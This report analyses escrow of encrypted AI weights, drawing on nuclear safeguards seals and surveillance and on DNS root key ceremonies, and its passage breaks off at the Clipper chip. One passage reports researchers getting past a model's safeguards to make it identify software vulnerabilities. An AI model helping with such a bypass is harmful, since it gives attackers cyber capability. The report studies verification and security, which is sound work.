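# Witnessed sealing and chain of custody for encrypted AI weights in escrow

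## Escrowed AI weights and why a locked file is hard to trust

In escrow, one party deposits something that another may take later if agreed conditions are met. Here, the developer of an AI model, perhaps together with its government, would deposit the model. The beneficiaries would be countries or international bodies that cannot build such a model themselves and want a lasting claim on the use of one. Few depositors would hand over a valuable and possibly dangerous model in working order, so the deposit would be an encrypted file, with the means of decrypting it divided among several holders. This protects the depositor, but the beneficiary cannot read the file and has only a promise about what it contains.

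Witnessed sealing is one way to back the promise. The beneficiaries send people to watch the encryption, then keep the file, the keys and the equipment sealed and under camera surveillance.

### What the beneficiaries would hold

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, that training produces. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government would cope with AI-related threats, singles out weights for protection because they embody the computing power, data and algorithmic work behind the model, and because in some cases a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. Weights are also portable. A trillion of them at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on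 one hard drive.

Encryption turns the file into ciphertext, which nobody can read without the key, a number much shorter than the file. In *Tessera* (2026), a design for running protected models on small devices, the developer generates a random 256-bit (32-byte) key for each model and encrypts the weights with it. There are about 10^77 such keys, far too many to try, so someone who has the two-terabyte file but not the key cannot use the weights.

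No beneficiary would want a single person to hold those 32 bytes, and neither would the depositor. The remedy is to divide the key into shares and set a threshold, the number of shares that must come together before anyone can decrypt. The usual method goes back to the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979. To require $t$ shares, the person dividing the key $k$ picks random numbers $a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}$ and forms the curve

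$$f(x) = k + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots + a_{t-1}x^{t-1}$$

in arithmetic modulo a large prime. Each holder receives one point on the curve. Any $t$ points fix the curve, and with it the key, which is the curve's value at zero. With $t-1$ points, every possible key still fits equally well, so a group one short of the threshold knows no more about the key than a stranger does.

A digest is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. The common function SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file changes the digest, and nobody knows how to build two files with the same digest. A beneficiary who records the digest of the ciphertext on the day of the deposit can compute it again ten years later to check whether the file has changed.

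### The cut-off of June 2026

For years, US export controls had covered the chips and tools that power AI but not foreign access to the models, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. That changed on Friday 12 June 2026, when the American developer Anthropic received a directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026) attributes the order to the Commerce Department, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British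 defence think tank RUSI, names the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as the sender.

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. It had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that weaker models could identify the same ones, but it still trained a new filter, which by its own figures blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government access to future models of this kind before release. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported Lutnick's account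 that officials had spent the interval making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

Some of the users who lost access had only just gained it. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write in *Access is Not Safety* that on 2 June Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, to European organisations such as NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. (They say these bodies received Mythos 5 that day, which seems inconsistent with Anthropic's release date of 9 June.) They object that a private company grants Europe its strongest cyber capability, under licence from a foreign government that can revoke it at will. European leaders met Anthropic's chief executive at the G7 summit during the suspension, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive.

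The interruption lasted only 18 days, and American customers lost access too. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks Washington did not mean to hurt its allies, who were collateral damage of a domestic cybersecurity decision. He concludes that no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI. One episode is not enough to support that conclusion, though Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, notes that OpenAI was also asked to confine its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The June episode does show a beneficiary that one letter can end foreign access within hours, for reasons unrelated to the foreign customers.

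*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new international institutions, compares giving countries internet access to a centrally run model with transferring the model itself to licensed bodies in each participating country. It expects that some states will want the weights. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, count technological self-determination among the reasons for spreading access to AI, and warn that a powerful state could use shared access to coerce others. But transferring the weights outright carries a security risk. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that an adversary who obtains weights could strip out the model's safeguards and redistribute it.

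An order that stops a company's servers does not affect an escrowed copy of the weights on a disk in another country. But such a copy would have helped in June only if enough key shares to meet the threshold were also beyond the US government's reach, the release conditions covered this sort of suspension, and the beneficiary had the chips to run the model. The US government could also forbid the deposit.

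### A model divided among nine countries

The philosopher William MacAskill had sketched a related arrangement in January. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a work-in-progress note about a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Its draft treaty names nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. "If technically feasible", the project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founding members agreed. The stated purpose is to guard against defection by the United States, for example if it seized the data centres after the project succeeded.

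Decryption requires two thirds of the nine countries, or six, so the United States would need five partners. Under the note's voting rules, releasing the weights requires two thirds of the votes as well as two thirds of the founding members, so the United States can block a release with its 52% of the votes. The encryption rule gives it no veto, so six of the other eight countries could open the file without it, which MacAskill may not have intended.

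The note does not say how the holders would know what they hold. A company would train the model and, presumably, prepare the encrypted parts. The candidates Forethought lists are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all American or American-owned. Canada would receive its part and would have to trust that six such parts add up to the project's current model. A safeguard against American defection would then depend on the honesty of a firm under American jurisdiction. The omission is understandable, since the note sketches a whole institution and gives the encryption two sentences, but any escrow of weights has the same problem.

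### Four ways a deposit can fail

The file may contain a different model, since a depositor could encrypt last year's version, a smaller model, or one it has secretly made worse. Similar substitutions are a known concern when customers use models over the internet. The Future of Life Institute describes a provider that has one model audited and then deploys another, with no way for users to tell. Sharif, in a draft standard for signing AI models, lists providers that silently swap in weaker models. Those customers can at least question the model and may notice suspicious answers, but someone holding only an encrypted file cannot test the model inside.

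The file may hold the right model and still be damaged or incomplete. A copying error or one missing segment out of several hundred could cause this without anyone acting in bad faith. Weights alone are also not enough for a working system. Codekeeper, which sells escrow for AI systems to businesses, argues that such a system includes fine-tuned layers, prompts and deployment configurations as well as the underlying model. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but the point is sound, since weights are unusable without the software that runs them.

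The key may also fail to open the file, either because someone divided the wrong key or because a holder received a false share. Shamir's method does not detect these errors by itself. Any six points yield some curve and therefore some number, which looks as random as the true key would. The cipher may not detect a wrong key either. *Tessera* encrypts in counter mode, where the key generates a long stream of random-looking bits that the computer combines with the weights bit by bit. A wrong key generates a different stream, so decryption finishes without an error but produces noise.

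Finally, somebody may alter the file after it has been deposited correctly, and encryption does not prevent this. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), a paper on guarding models in small devices, acknowledges that encrypting a stored model stops theft of its contents but not denial-of-service attacks, such as wiping or corrupting the file.

Digests address only this last failure. If the beneficiary recorded the digest at the time of deposit, any later change to the file will show, but the digest cannot repair the file, so the beneficiary will want a second copy somewhere else. A signature also identifies who signed the file. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) recommends that developers sign their models so that users can check where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since. However, a depositor can sign the wrong model as easily as the right one. Both tools can show that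 a file hasn't changed since it was hashed or signed, but neither can show that it was the right file at that point.

The other three failures stay hidden because the cipher is working properly. Without the key, nobody can tell a good cipher's output from random bits, whatever the input was. If a depositor encrypts a frontier model, an obsolete one and two terabytes of zeros, the beneficiary can tell the three ciphertexts apart only by length, which padding can hide. A file format may leave a readable header with the names and sizes of the parts inside, but the depositor writes that header, so it isn't independent evidence of the contents. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a proposed format for distributing encrypted language models, aims to make it computationally infeasible for an adversary who has the whole file and any inspection tool, but not the keys, to recover anything meaningful. An escrow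 beneficiary is in the same position, so the secrecy that makes the depositor willing to hand over the file also keeps the beneficiary from checking it.

Some ciphers attach a tag that reveals a wrong key or an altered file. Checking the tag requires the key, so the beneficiary learns the result only when the file is opened. Even then, the tag doesn't show that the file contains the weights, since encrypted zeros would also pass. A trial opening would reveal more about the contents, but it would expose the weights, and once someone encrypted them again, the beneficiary would have another locked file it couldn't check.

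The beneficiary opens the file only when the release conditions are met, and by then the depositor has probably withdrawn service, fallen out with the beneficiary or ceased to exist. If the file turns out to hold two terabytes of noise instead of weights, the only party that could replace it may be unwilling or unable to help.

### Witnesses, machines or neither

Witnessed sealing is meant to collect evidence about the file before encryption makes it unreadable. Nuclear inspectors similarly watch spent fuel being loaded into a cask, because the contents are much harder to check once the lid is on. At a sealing session, the beneficiaries' witnesses would watch the weights go into the encrypting machine and the ciphertext come out, see the key made and divided, and take the digest home. This would address the risks of a wrong model, an incomplete file or a wrong key. To address later alteration,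 seals, cameras and a custody record would have to show, for years, that the file, key shares and equipment remained as the witnesses left them.

People disagree about whether a beneficiary should trust witnesses, and it can take three positions. The first is to rely on them, as nuclear safeguards do. Nobody appears to have argued at length for doing this with AI weights, so the case for it is inferred from practice in other fields.

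Escrow can rely on machines and proofs instead of people, and several papers explore this approach. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that hardware-enforced custody of weights could support verifiable commitments between countries about who has access to a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which the chips encrypt the weights during training and an oversight body controls decryption. Other work relies on mathematical proof or on attestation, a signed statement by a chip about the hardware and software it is running. This work includes *Training Witnesses* (2026), whose "witnesses" are certificates that software produces as a model trains, rather than human observers.

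A sealed deposit of AI weights may not hold against a determined state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers encrypting weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them, and concludes that this would probably not survive physical attacks on the chips without substantial hardening. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker (2025) finds that research must progress significantly before states could confidently verify one another's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Baker writes about treaties on AI development and deployment, so applying this finding to escrow is an inference, but a sealed deposit would face the same kind of opponent.

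Searches of the web and of preprints in late 2026 found no developer or government that had sealed AI weights in front of a beneficiary's witnesses, and no published specification for doing so. The closest documents cover only parts of the process. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets rules for facilities that hold sensitive weights, requires large transfers out of its protected enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media with appropriate physical safeguards, to prevent theft in transit. Sharif's draft covers signing weights and managing keys, but its stated scope does not include witnessed encryption.

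## The nuclear safeguards case for watching a container being closed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. This work is called safeguards. As of 30 June 2025, the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. It reports carrying out more than 3,000 field verification activities in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

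Much of this work concerns spent fuel, which is removed from a reactor after use and contains plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as the amount from which somebody might make a bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much within three months. *Safeguards Approaches for Very Long-Term Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2013), from Argonne National Laboratory, an American research centre, cites IAEA figures showing that reactor cores and spent fuel held nearly 137,000 such amounts in 2011, over three quarters of everything under safeguards. Some spent fuel is now stored in closed metal and concrete casks, where it may stay for a hundred years.

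The site operator owns the fuel, the crane and the cask, and does all the handling. The inspectors bring their own instruments, seals and cameras. A beneficiary of escrowed weights would start from a position similar to the inspectors', since the depositor owns the model and would do most of the work on it.

### Continuity of knowledge

The IAEA's main safeguards tool is accountancy. Operators record how much nuclear material they hold and where, and inspectors count and measure the material to check those records. Containment and surveillance support accountancy. Containment uses walls, lids and other structures, with seals on the openings, to make it hard to reach the material unnoticed. Surveillance is observation by people or instruments. The model agreement behind most safeguards, quoted in the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Facilities for Long Term Spent Fuel* (2018),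 gives accountancy "fundamental importance" and calls containment and surveillance "important complementary measures".

Casks have changed that ranking. In the survey *Containment and Surveillance* (about 2008), Richter explains that the lawyers had reactors and fuel factories in mind, where inspectors could still get at the material. Much of it is now behind heavy shielding or in thick-walled casks that nobody plans to open for stocktaking. For this fuel, inspectors have to rely on knowing that the cask has stayed shut instead of taking a fresh measurement.

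The IAEA describes continuity of knowledge as a process in which inspectors use containment, surveillance and monitoring to protect information they have already verified, by detecting any attempt to change the item. Finch, Chernikova and colleagues (2018), in *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal*, prefer an older definition by Blair and Rowe, in which continuity is the uninterrupted and authentic information itself. They call it an outcome that inspectors must first attain and then maintain. This definition is more useful for escrow because it separates attaining knowledge from maintaining it. Even a perfect seal can't preserve knowledge of a cask that nobody checked beforehand.

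### One cask from pool to storage

Spent fuel first cools for some years in a deep pool. It comes in assemblies, which are bundles of thin rods or pins about three metres long, and each assembly has an identifying mark. An inspector stands on a bridge over the pool, counts the assemblies and reads the marks, sometimes with an underwater camera. She also looks through a viewer at the faint glow that irradiated fuel gives off in water. The water must be clear and its surface still.

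The fuel's glow shows that it has been in a reactor, which rules out a dummy, but not how much plutonium it contains. To check that, the operator can lift an assembly into a fork detector, which measures its neutrons and gamma rays, and the inspector compares the readings with the fuel's declared history. If an assembly can be taken apart, inspectors use the best approved method of finding missing pins. If it is welded together, they have sometimes only checked that it is not a dummy. The IAEA asks for the best method available and sets no absolute standard of accuracy. It may also want the operator to leave the assembly alone for up to three working days while headquarters staff review the data.

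Next, the crane lowers the assemblies into the cask. Older casks hold as few as four assemblies from a pressurised-water reactor and newer ones up to 33, according to Argonne National Laboratory. An inspector stays with the fuel from the measurement until the cask is closed, or cameras, seals and radiation monitors cover it, or both. *The NINO (No Inspector, No Operator system) cask-loading safeguards system*, a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory that apparently dates from 1987, notes that it is generally difficult to determine from camera pictures what has gone into a cask. Pictures alone are therefore poor evidence for the IAEA, which needs to know for certain how many assemblies went into a cask that will stay shut for years.

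The operator then fits the lid. The inspector attaches a seal that must be broken to lift the lid, and records the seal's identity and the cask it belongs to. Some casks take a special bolt in place of an ordinary lid bolt. It contains a random pattern of metal discs, which an ultrasonic reader can recognise, and a brittle part that breaks if someone tries to remove the bolt. If the cask travels to another site, the inspectors can mount a battery-powered neutron detector on the outside, which records any change in radiation for up to eight weeks.

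At the storage site, cameras take over and record still pictures at set intervals. The IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* (about 2016) gives a range from one second to ten minutes or more. The interval can be long in a storage hall because moving a cask takes time and requires a crane. Richter gives the working rule that any movement should appear in at least two pictures, so that the inspector can tell which way the item went.

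Returning inspectors check the seal, its attachment and the cask itself. Finch and colleagues count these as three parts of one sealing system, and an inspector has to examine all three because someone could cut through the cask wall without touching the seal. Richter thought the walls received too little attention. Inspectors mostly checked them for tampering by eye, and there were many kinds of container. A newer technique maps the weld around a lid with a laser, and a later scan shows whether someone has cut the weld and made a new one. The IAEA also remeasures a small random sample of its sealed material to check the whole method.

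### Why nobody wants to measure the fuel again

The thick walls of a storage cask hold in the radiation that an inspector would want to measure. To reach the fuel assemblies inside, the operator would have to open the cask and handle them by remote control, exposing staff to radiation. Operators, safety regulators and inspectors all prefer to leave the cask shut.

Even if inspectors could open a cask, they often could not measure its contents precisely. The IAEA says that measurements of the uranium or plutonium in spent fuel are often accurate only to within about 10% at best, while a single pin may hold 1% or less of the total. Somebody could therefore remove several pins without the loss exceeding the measurement error. The IAEA concludes that methods which detect the removal of one or two pins can be more rigorous than measuring the plutonium. This is the safeguards community's best argument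 for watching. An inspector who has good evidence that an assembly left the reactor whole and that nobody has touched it since knows more about its plutonium than she could learn by measuring it.

The IAEA prefers not to rely on a single device for surveillance, because so much then depends on it. A storage place can be formally designated "difficult to access" only if its contents are hard to reach and attempts to reach them are easy to detect. For such places the IAEA recommends dual containment and surveillance. At least two devices must cover every plausible route by which material could leave, and no single trick or breakdown may disable both. The devices usually work on different physical principles, as a seal and a camera do.

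A second copy of the same device gives less protection than a different, independent one. Suppose a cheat has a one in ten chance of getting past each device. His chance of getting past two independent devices is one in a hundred, but it stays at one in ten if both are the same model and one trick works on both. These figures are illustrative, and inspectors can't supply real ones. Richter points out that they can calculate a probability of detection only where somebody regularly measures stocks and flows, and that containment and surveillance can give only indications of possible diversion. An inspector who finds a broken seal has reason to investigate. Finding the seal intact is a reason for confidence, though nobody can express that confidence as a percentage.

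### How the seals work

These seals are meant to ensure that no one can open the container without leaving a sign, but none of them would stop a thief.

The IAEA's best-known seal is a small metal cap. Its predecessor was a US Internal Revenue Service seal that the IAEA adopted in 1966. The inspector threads a wire through the fastening on a cask's lid and knots it inside the cap, whose two halves cannot then be separated without damage. The inner surface carries random scratches, which staff photograph before they issue the seal. At the next visit, the inspector cuts the wire, fits a new seal and takes the old one back to Vienna, where staff compare the scratches with the photograph. The seal is cheap and robust and needs no power. But staff make this comparison only after the seal is removed, so if it turns out to be a forgery, the cask may have been open at any time since the previous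 visit.

Inspectors can check a fibre-optic seal on the spot, without removing it. The common type, called COBRA, has a loop of many plastic fibres whose ends meet inside the seal's body. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random. Light shone through the loop then produces a pattern that even the manufacturer could not have predicted, and the inspector photographs it. Years later, an inspector can shine light through the loop again and compare the new pattern with the photograph.

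Unlike these two seals, an electronic seal records when a container was opened. The IAEA's first routine model, VACOSS, sent a light pulse round a fibre loop every quarter of a second and stored the date, time and duration of every opening. Its successor, EOSS, came into use in 2006. It sends laser light through a much thinner fibre, which is harder to tap or bypass, and raises an alarm if light arrives while its own laser is off. According to Richter, it also monitors the temperature and erases its secret keys when it gets very cold, because an attacker might freeze the seal so that its memory kept the keys after he cut the power. Electronic seals suit a container that people must open from time to time, because each legitimate opening leaves an entry that the inspector can compare with what the operator declared. But their batteries and electronics wear out and become obsolete.

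The published counts are not recent. In 2006 the IAEA used about 18,000 metal seals and 1,200 COBRA seals a year, as well as some 1,500 VACOSS seals. By about 2016 it was distributing and verifying about 16,000 metal seals a year and deploying about 2,000 COBRA seals, usually alongside a metal seal. It had more than 23,000 seals in total in place.

The number of cameras has grown faster. The IAEA had about 60 optical surveillance systems in early 1976, when inspectors sometimes had to develop the film in hotel bathtubs. It maintained about 800 cameras in 2003 and over 1,400 by about 2016. Current cameras have housings that show tampering and three layers of cryptographic protection for the pictures. When Finch and colleagues listed the equipment in 2018, the metal cap seal was still in extensive use. The IAEA was testing a glass seal that shatters if tampered with, and it expected the new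 cameras to replace the older ones by 2020.

### Doing without the inspector

Sending an inspector to every cask loading is expensive. According to the Brookhaven paper, the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, would not be able to attend all the loadings expected in the coming years. An earlier proposal had the operator attach the seal in view of a camera linked to it. *The NINO (No Inspector, No Operator system) cask-loading safeguards system* expresses doubt that this would be credible enough for the safeguards community, and proposes a system that needs neither an inspector at the loading nor an operator's help with the seal.

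The option the paper doubted is the one that came into use. Around 2008, Richter described operators sealing transport and storage casks themselves, under camera surveillance, with electronic seals connected to the video system. About eight years later, the IAEA confirmed that operators and national authorities may attach or detach its electronic seals. The seals record each event so that inspectors can compare the records with the declarations.

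An operator with this freedom could have staff remove the seal from the real cask out of the camera's view while the camera records staff going through the same motions on an identical decoy. The link between seal and camera must therefore work only when the seal is in the picture, and the cask needs a mark of its own that an inspector can check.

The operator's role is also limited. An operator may attach a seal if an inspector checks it before it is removed, or may remove a seal that an inspector attached, so an inspector examines the seal on the cask at least once. In 2018, operators did not yet both attach and remove seals on the same transport cask. Finch and colleagues expected that this would almost certainly have to change once countries started moving fuel to permanent disposal sites, because seals would then be attached and removed regularly, possibly every day.

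The pressure to do without inspectors thus came from the number of casks. A weight escrow would face no comparable pressure, because a developer might deposit a new model only once or twice a year, and the beneficiary could send several people each time. The beneficiary would have little reason to let the depositor seal the deposit alone.

### Repositories, where nobody can look again

A geological repository is a mine for the permanent disposal of spent nuclear fuel. Before the fuel goes underground, workers at an encapsulation plant permanently seal the fuel assemblies in heavy canisters. This is the last chance to observe the individual assemblies. The canisters go into tunnels, which the operator then fills in. Finch and colleagues write that nobody can feasibly verify an assembly again once it is in place and the repository has closed, and that this makes inspectors rely on continuity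 of knowledge to an unprecedented degree.

Some familiar methods don't work in an underground repository. Engraving a number on a canister might start corrosion, so researchers have tried putting the identifier inside, for instance as a tungsten plate whose pattern of holes shows up in gamma rays. In 2018 this was still a laboratory demonstration. The surrounding rock is part of the container, and it has no sharp edge to put a seal on. The state therefore declares a restricted zone where nobody may dig, and inspectors watch for digging, perhaps with seismic sensors and satellite images. They also want to visit before construction begins, while they can still rule out a hidden tunnel.

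The safeguards community is prepared to accept that inspectors won't be able to measure the fuel again once it is sealed in a deep repository. Its experts decided to compensate by making the last measurement as good as possible and the monitoring after it more rigorous. This is the most encouraging precedent in the nuclear field for anyone who wants to seal AI weights in front of witnesses, but the papers describe a plan. Argonne National Laboratory noted in 2013 that no country had officially opened a deep repository, and Finch and colleagues were still writing about future sites in 2018. The long record of practice comes from casks and pools, where inspectors could in principle look again. That record also includes failures, most visibly in Iran, where the IAEA lost continuity of knowledge. A state's specialists may also be able to defeat a seal that would deter a power company.

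### The cask and the weights, step by step

The table sets the established practice for a cask beside the corresponding steps for weights, which are inference.

| Step | Spent-fuel cask | AI weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the contents | Inspectors read the marks, look for the glow and measure radiation | Witnesses need evidence about which model a file of numbers holds |
| Watch the transfer | An inspector counts assemblies as the crane lowers them | Witnesses see drives, cables and screens, while the file moves inside a machine |
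| Close the container | The operator fits a lid that everyone can see | Software encrypts the file, and the result looks random whatever went in |
| Record the closing | The inspector notes the seal's identity and its reference image | Each witness writes down the digest of the ciphertext |
| Store | Seals and cameras cover one heavy object in one place | Seals and cameras cover key shares and equipment, and copies of the ciphertext can sit in several countries |
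| Check later | Inspectors examine the seal, the cask and the pictures | Anyone with the ciphertext computes the digest again, and inspectors examine the seals on the key shares |
| Recover from a gap in the watching | The operator opens the cask for a new measurement, if that is still possible | The digest settles the matter for the ciphertext, but no test shows whether someone copied a key share |

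Nuclear safeguards depend on fuel being in only one place at a time. Anyone who takes an assembly leaves an empty slot in the rack and has to get a radioactive object three metres long past the cameras. Copying a file leaves the original in place with the same digest. The copy can go out on a small drive or through a cable, and a camera in the storage room would record nothing unusual.

Copying is a greater risk to the depositor than to the beneficiary. The beneficiary loses nothing if someone copies the ciphertext, and will want a spare copy anyway. The depositor is at risk if someone copies the weights before encryption or collects enough key shares to decrypt them. A key share is short enough to photograph, so its seal has to show that nobody has read it, whereas a seal on a cask of nuclear fuel has to show that the fuel is still there. Returning a key share after someone has read it does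 not make it secret again.

The second difference is how much of the closing an observer can see. An inspector at the pool can see assemblies go into the cask and the lid go on, but a witness at a sealing session can see only that someone has started a program and that a progress bar is moving. The program could be encrypting a different file, or using a key other than the one in the shares, and the screen would look the same, because the machine under suspicion also controls the display.

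Nuclear inspectors can't see plutonium either, so they use the fork detector and the fuel's glow to infer what is there. The physics of the fuel produces those signals, and inspectors can check the detector against a known source. Weights are numbers in a file and emit no such signals, so witnesses would have to make the invisible steps checkable some other way, for example by computing digests on a machine they trust, without learning the weights. Inspectors who try to verify nuclear warheads face a similar restriction, because the object they want to measure is secret.

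After the container is closed, encrypted weights are easier to verify than nuclear fuel. The beneficiary can compute the ciphertext's digest to confirm, without relying on a seal, that the ciphertext is the one its witnesses recorded. An inspector cannot compute a comparable number from the outside of a cask to prove that the fuel is unchanged. At 200 megabytes a second, an ordinary speed for a hard drive, a computer can read two terabytes in under three hours, so the beneficiary could repeat the test every month or after a break-in.

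The file needs unbroken watching only from when witnesses are satisfied that they have the right weights until they write down the digest of the ciphertext, perhaps a day or two. A mistake in that period is as permanent as one at an encapsulation plant, because nobody can look inside again without decrypting the weights. The key shares need watching for as long as the deposit lasts. Their holders could record digests of them too, but they would have to take a share out and enter it into a computer for every check, and a matching digest would not show that nobody had copied the share. To protect the shares' secrecy, the parties would depend on seals and cameras for years, as the IAEA does for its casks.

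## Key ceremonies, escrow deposits and hand-carried weights as precedents

Engineers already keep the internet's root key, a secret number, under seals and cameras for years at a time, and outsiders have watched them use it since 2010. In a US wiretapping scheme of the 1990s, in cryptocurrencies and in ordinary business contracts, people have also trusted digital secrets because of who was present. In most of these cases somebody could test the result soon afterwards, which a beneficiary with an encrypted model cannot do.

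### A signing ceremony for the root key

The domain name system (DNS) translates web addresses into the numerical addresses of computers. It has little built-in protection against forged answers, and Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) mentions phishing and redirected email among the consequences. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures. The owner of a private key signs the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not produce one. The root key signs a second set of keys, which sign the top level of the directory, and further signatures extend the chain to individual domains. Every computer that checks these signatures starts from the root key, so a thief who copied its private half could forge the top of the chain.

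ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the DNS, keeps the private half in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that hold a key and use it without revealing it. The modules never connect to a network, and one that detects tampering can destroy its key. They sit in two guarded facilities, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. To use them ICANN holds a key ceremony, a scripted procedure in front of witnesses. One of those witnesses describes it in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). (APNIC is the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region.)

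ICANN calls these witnesses Trusted Community Representatives. They come from all over the world, and each holds a physical key. One of the safes contains a personal box for each of them, with the credentials that activate the modules. According to a reply quoted in Kisteleki's *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (2020), a box opens only with two keys used together, the representative's and the ceremony administrator's. Other people control the safes. At least three representatives have to attend, according to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). To sign something in secret, an administrator would therefore need three representatives' keys and the help of the colleagues who open the safes.

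On the day, staff log everyone who enters or leaves the secure area. They take the modules, sealed in tamper-evident bags, out of a safe, and the representatives look for damage and check the serial numbers against the record. ICANN's staff then do the signing, following a script step by step, and the representatives never handle the cryptographic material. Usually, someone reads out the digest of the file to be signed, and a representative of Verisign, which prepares the root directory, confirms that it matches the file Verisign sent. Witnesses countersign the record, and anyone can watch the live video. Afterwards the modules go into fresh bags with new numbers. Each ceremony ends with a review, and these reviews have led to changes as small as adding a plastic shield that stops people from inspecting the contacts on a memory card.

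A witness at a key ceremony can confirm that the right people followed the script and used the same devices as last time. She can't see inside the hardware security module that holds the key, so she relies on the module's US government certification as evidence that the key never leaves it. If somebody had copied the key when it was new, later ceremonies would look no different to her.

Anyone can use the public key to check the signatures produced at the key ceremony without relying on a witness, and computers all over the internet do so every day. A bad signature would cause failures that nobody could hide. For an escrowed model, however, the word of the beneficiary's witnesses might be the only evidence that the right file went into escrow.

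### A stuck safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth root key signing ceremony, staff at El Segundo were replacing the locks on both safes. They replaced the first without trouble, but the old lock on the second safe failed and would no longer open. *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), a notice from IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the ceremonies, said the contents were not at risk. Representatives and auditors who had travelled to California for what was normally a two-day visit had to wait while workers drilled into the safe. By 15 February the safe was open and a new lock was on the way, and Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, announced a start at midnight UTC, about three days late.

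The delay did no damage, because the DNS could run on signatures from earlier ceremonies. A country that has just lost access to a model and wants its escrowed copy might be less willing to wait. If key shares are kept in safes in several capitals, one of the safes will eventually jam, so the parties should create more shares than the threshold requires.

Two months later the witnesses couldn't travel. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that ICANN moved the April ceremony from Culpeper to El Segundo because of Covid-19, cut the agenda and admitted only a minimum of staff. Four representatives sent in their safe-deposit keys, and staff stood in for them. ICANN had consulted engineers about this option, and Myasoedov (2020) warned that using the credentials without the representatives present would "shatter confidence" in the whole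 model. The warning was too strong, since people still rely on the root key, but for one ceremony ICANN's own staff held both keys to the boxes, which the two-key system is meant to prevent. The people running a weight escrow could face the same temptation in worse circumstances, because the beneficiaries would want to open it during a crisis, when borders may be closed or the parties quarrelling.

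Both facilities are in the United States, and the APNIC witness also worries that a government order could keep foreign representatives out. The witness asks whether ICANN should add a facility near its offices in Geneva or Singapore. For a beneficiary who wants protection against an American cut-off like the one in June 2026, it would make sense to copy ICANN's procedure but not to put every site in the United States.

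### The key change of October 2026

ICANN has replaced the root key only twice. It recalled in July 2026 that it had delayed the first replacement by a year, to October 2018, because data had shown that many network operators hadn't updated their systems. The second took place on schedule on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, gives the time as 14:00 UTC. It adds that ICANN declared the change complete on 15 October, while still investigating reports that some systems had been affected. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

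ICANN spent years preparing to replace the DNS root key. Its slides, published by the network operators' group NOG.fi, show that it generated a replacement in 2023 but abandoned it because the security module was reaching the end of its life. ICANN generated another in 2024 and published it on 11 January 2025. Computers that update themselves accept a new root key only if the old key has signed it and it has been visible to them for at least 30 days. As Hackaday points out, someone who slipped in a false key would have to keep control of the infrastructure for over a month before those computers trusted it.

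An escrow that lasts ten years or more will have the same problem with ageing equipment. Someone will have to break the seals, move the key shares into new devices and seal them again, and every move gives people another chance to copy or damage a share. ICANN could generate a new key in 2023 because any suitable random number would work. But if the only working copy of a key to escrowed weights is lost when its module fails, the beneficiary would need the depositor to return with the weights and repeat the whole session.

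### Two agents in a programming room

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority decrypt them. Each chip had its own secret key. The government would split a copy of that key between two escrow bodies, and an investigator would need both halves. Telephone users had to trust that the chip's maker had kept no copy and that neither body could listen in alone.

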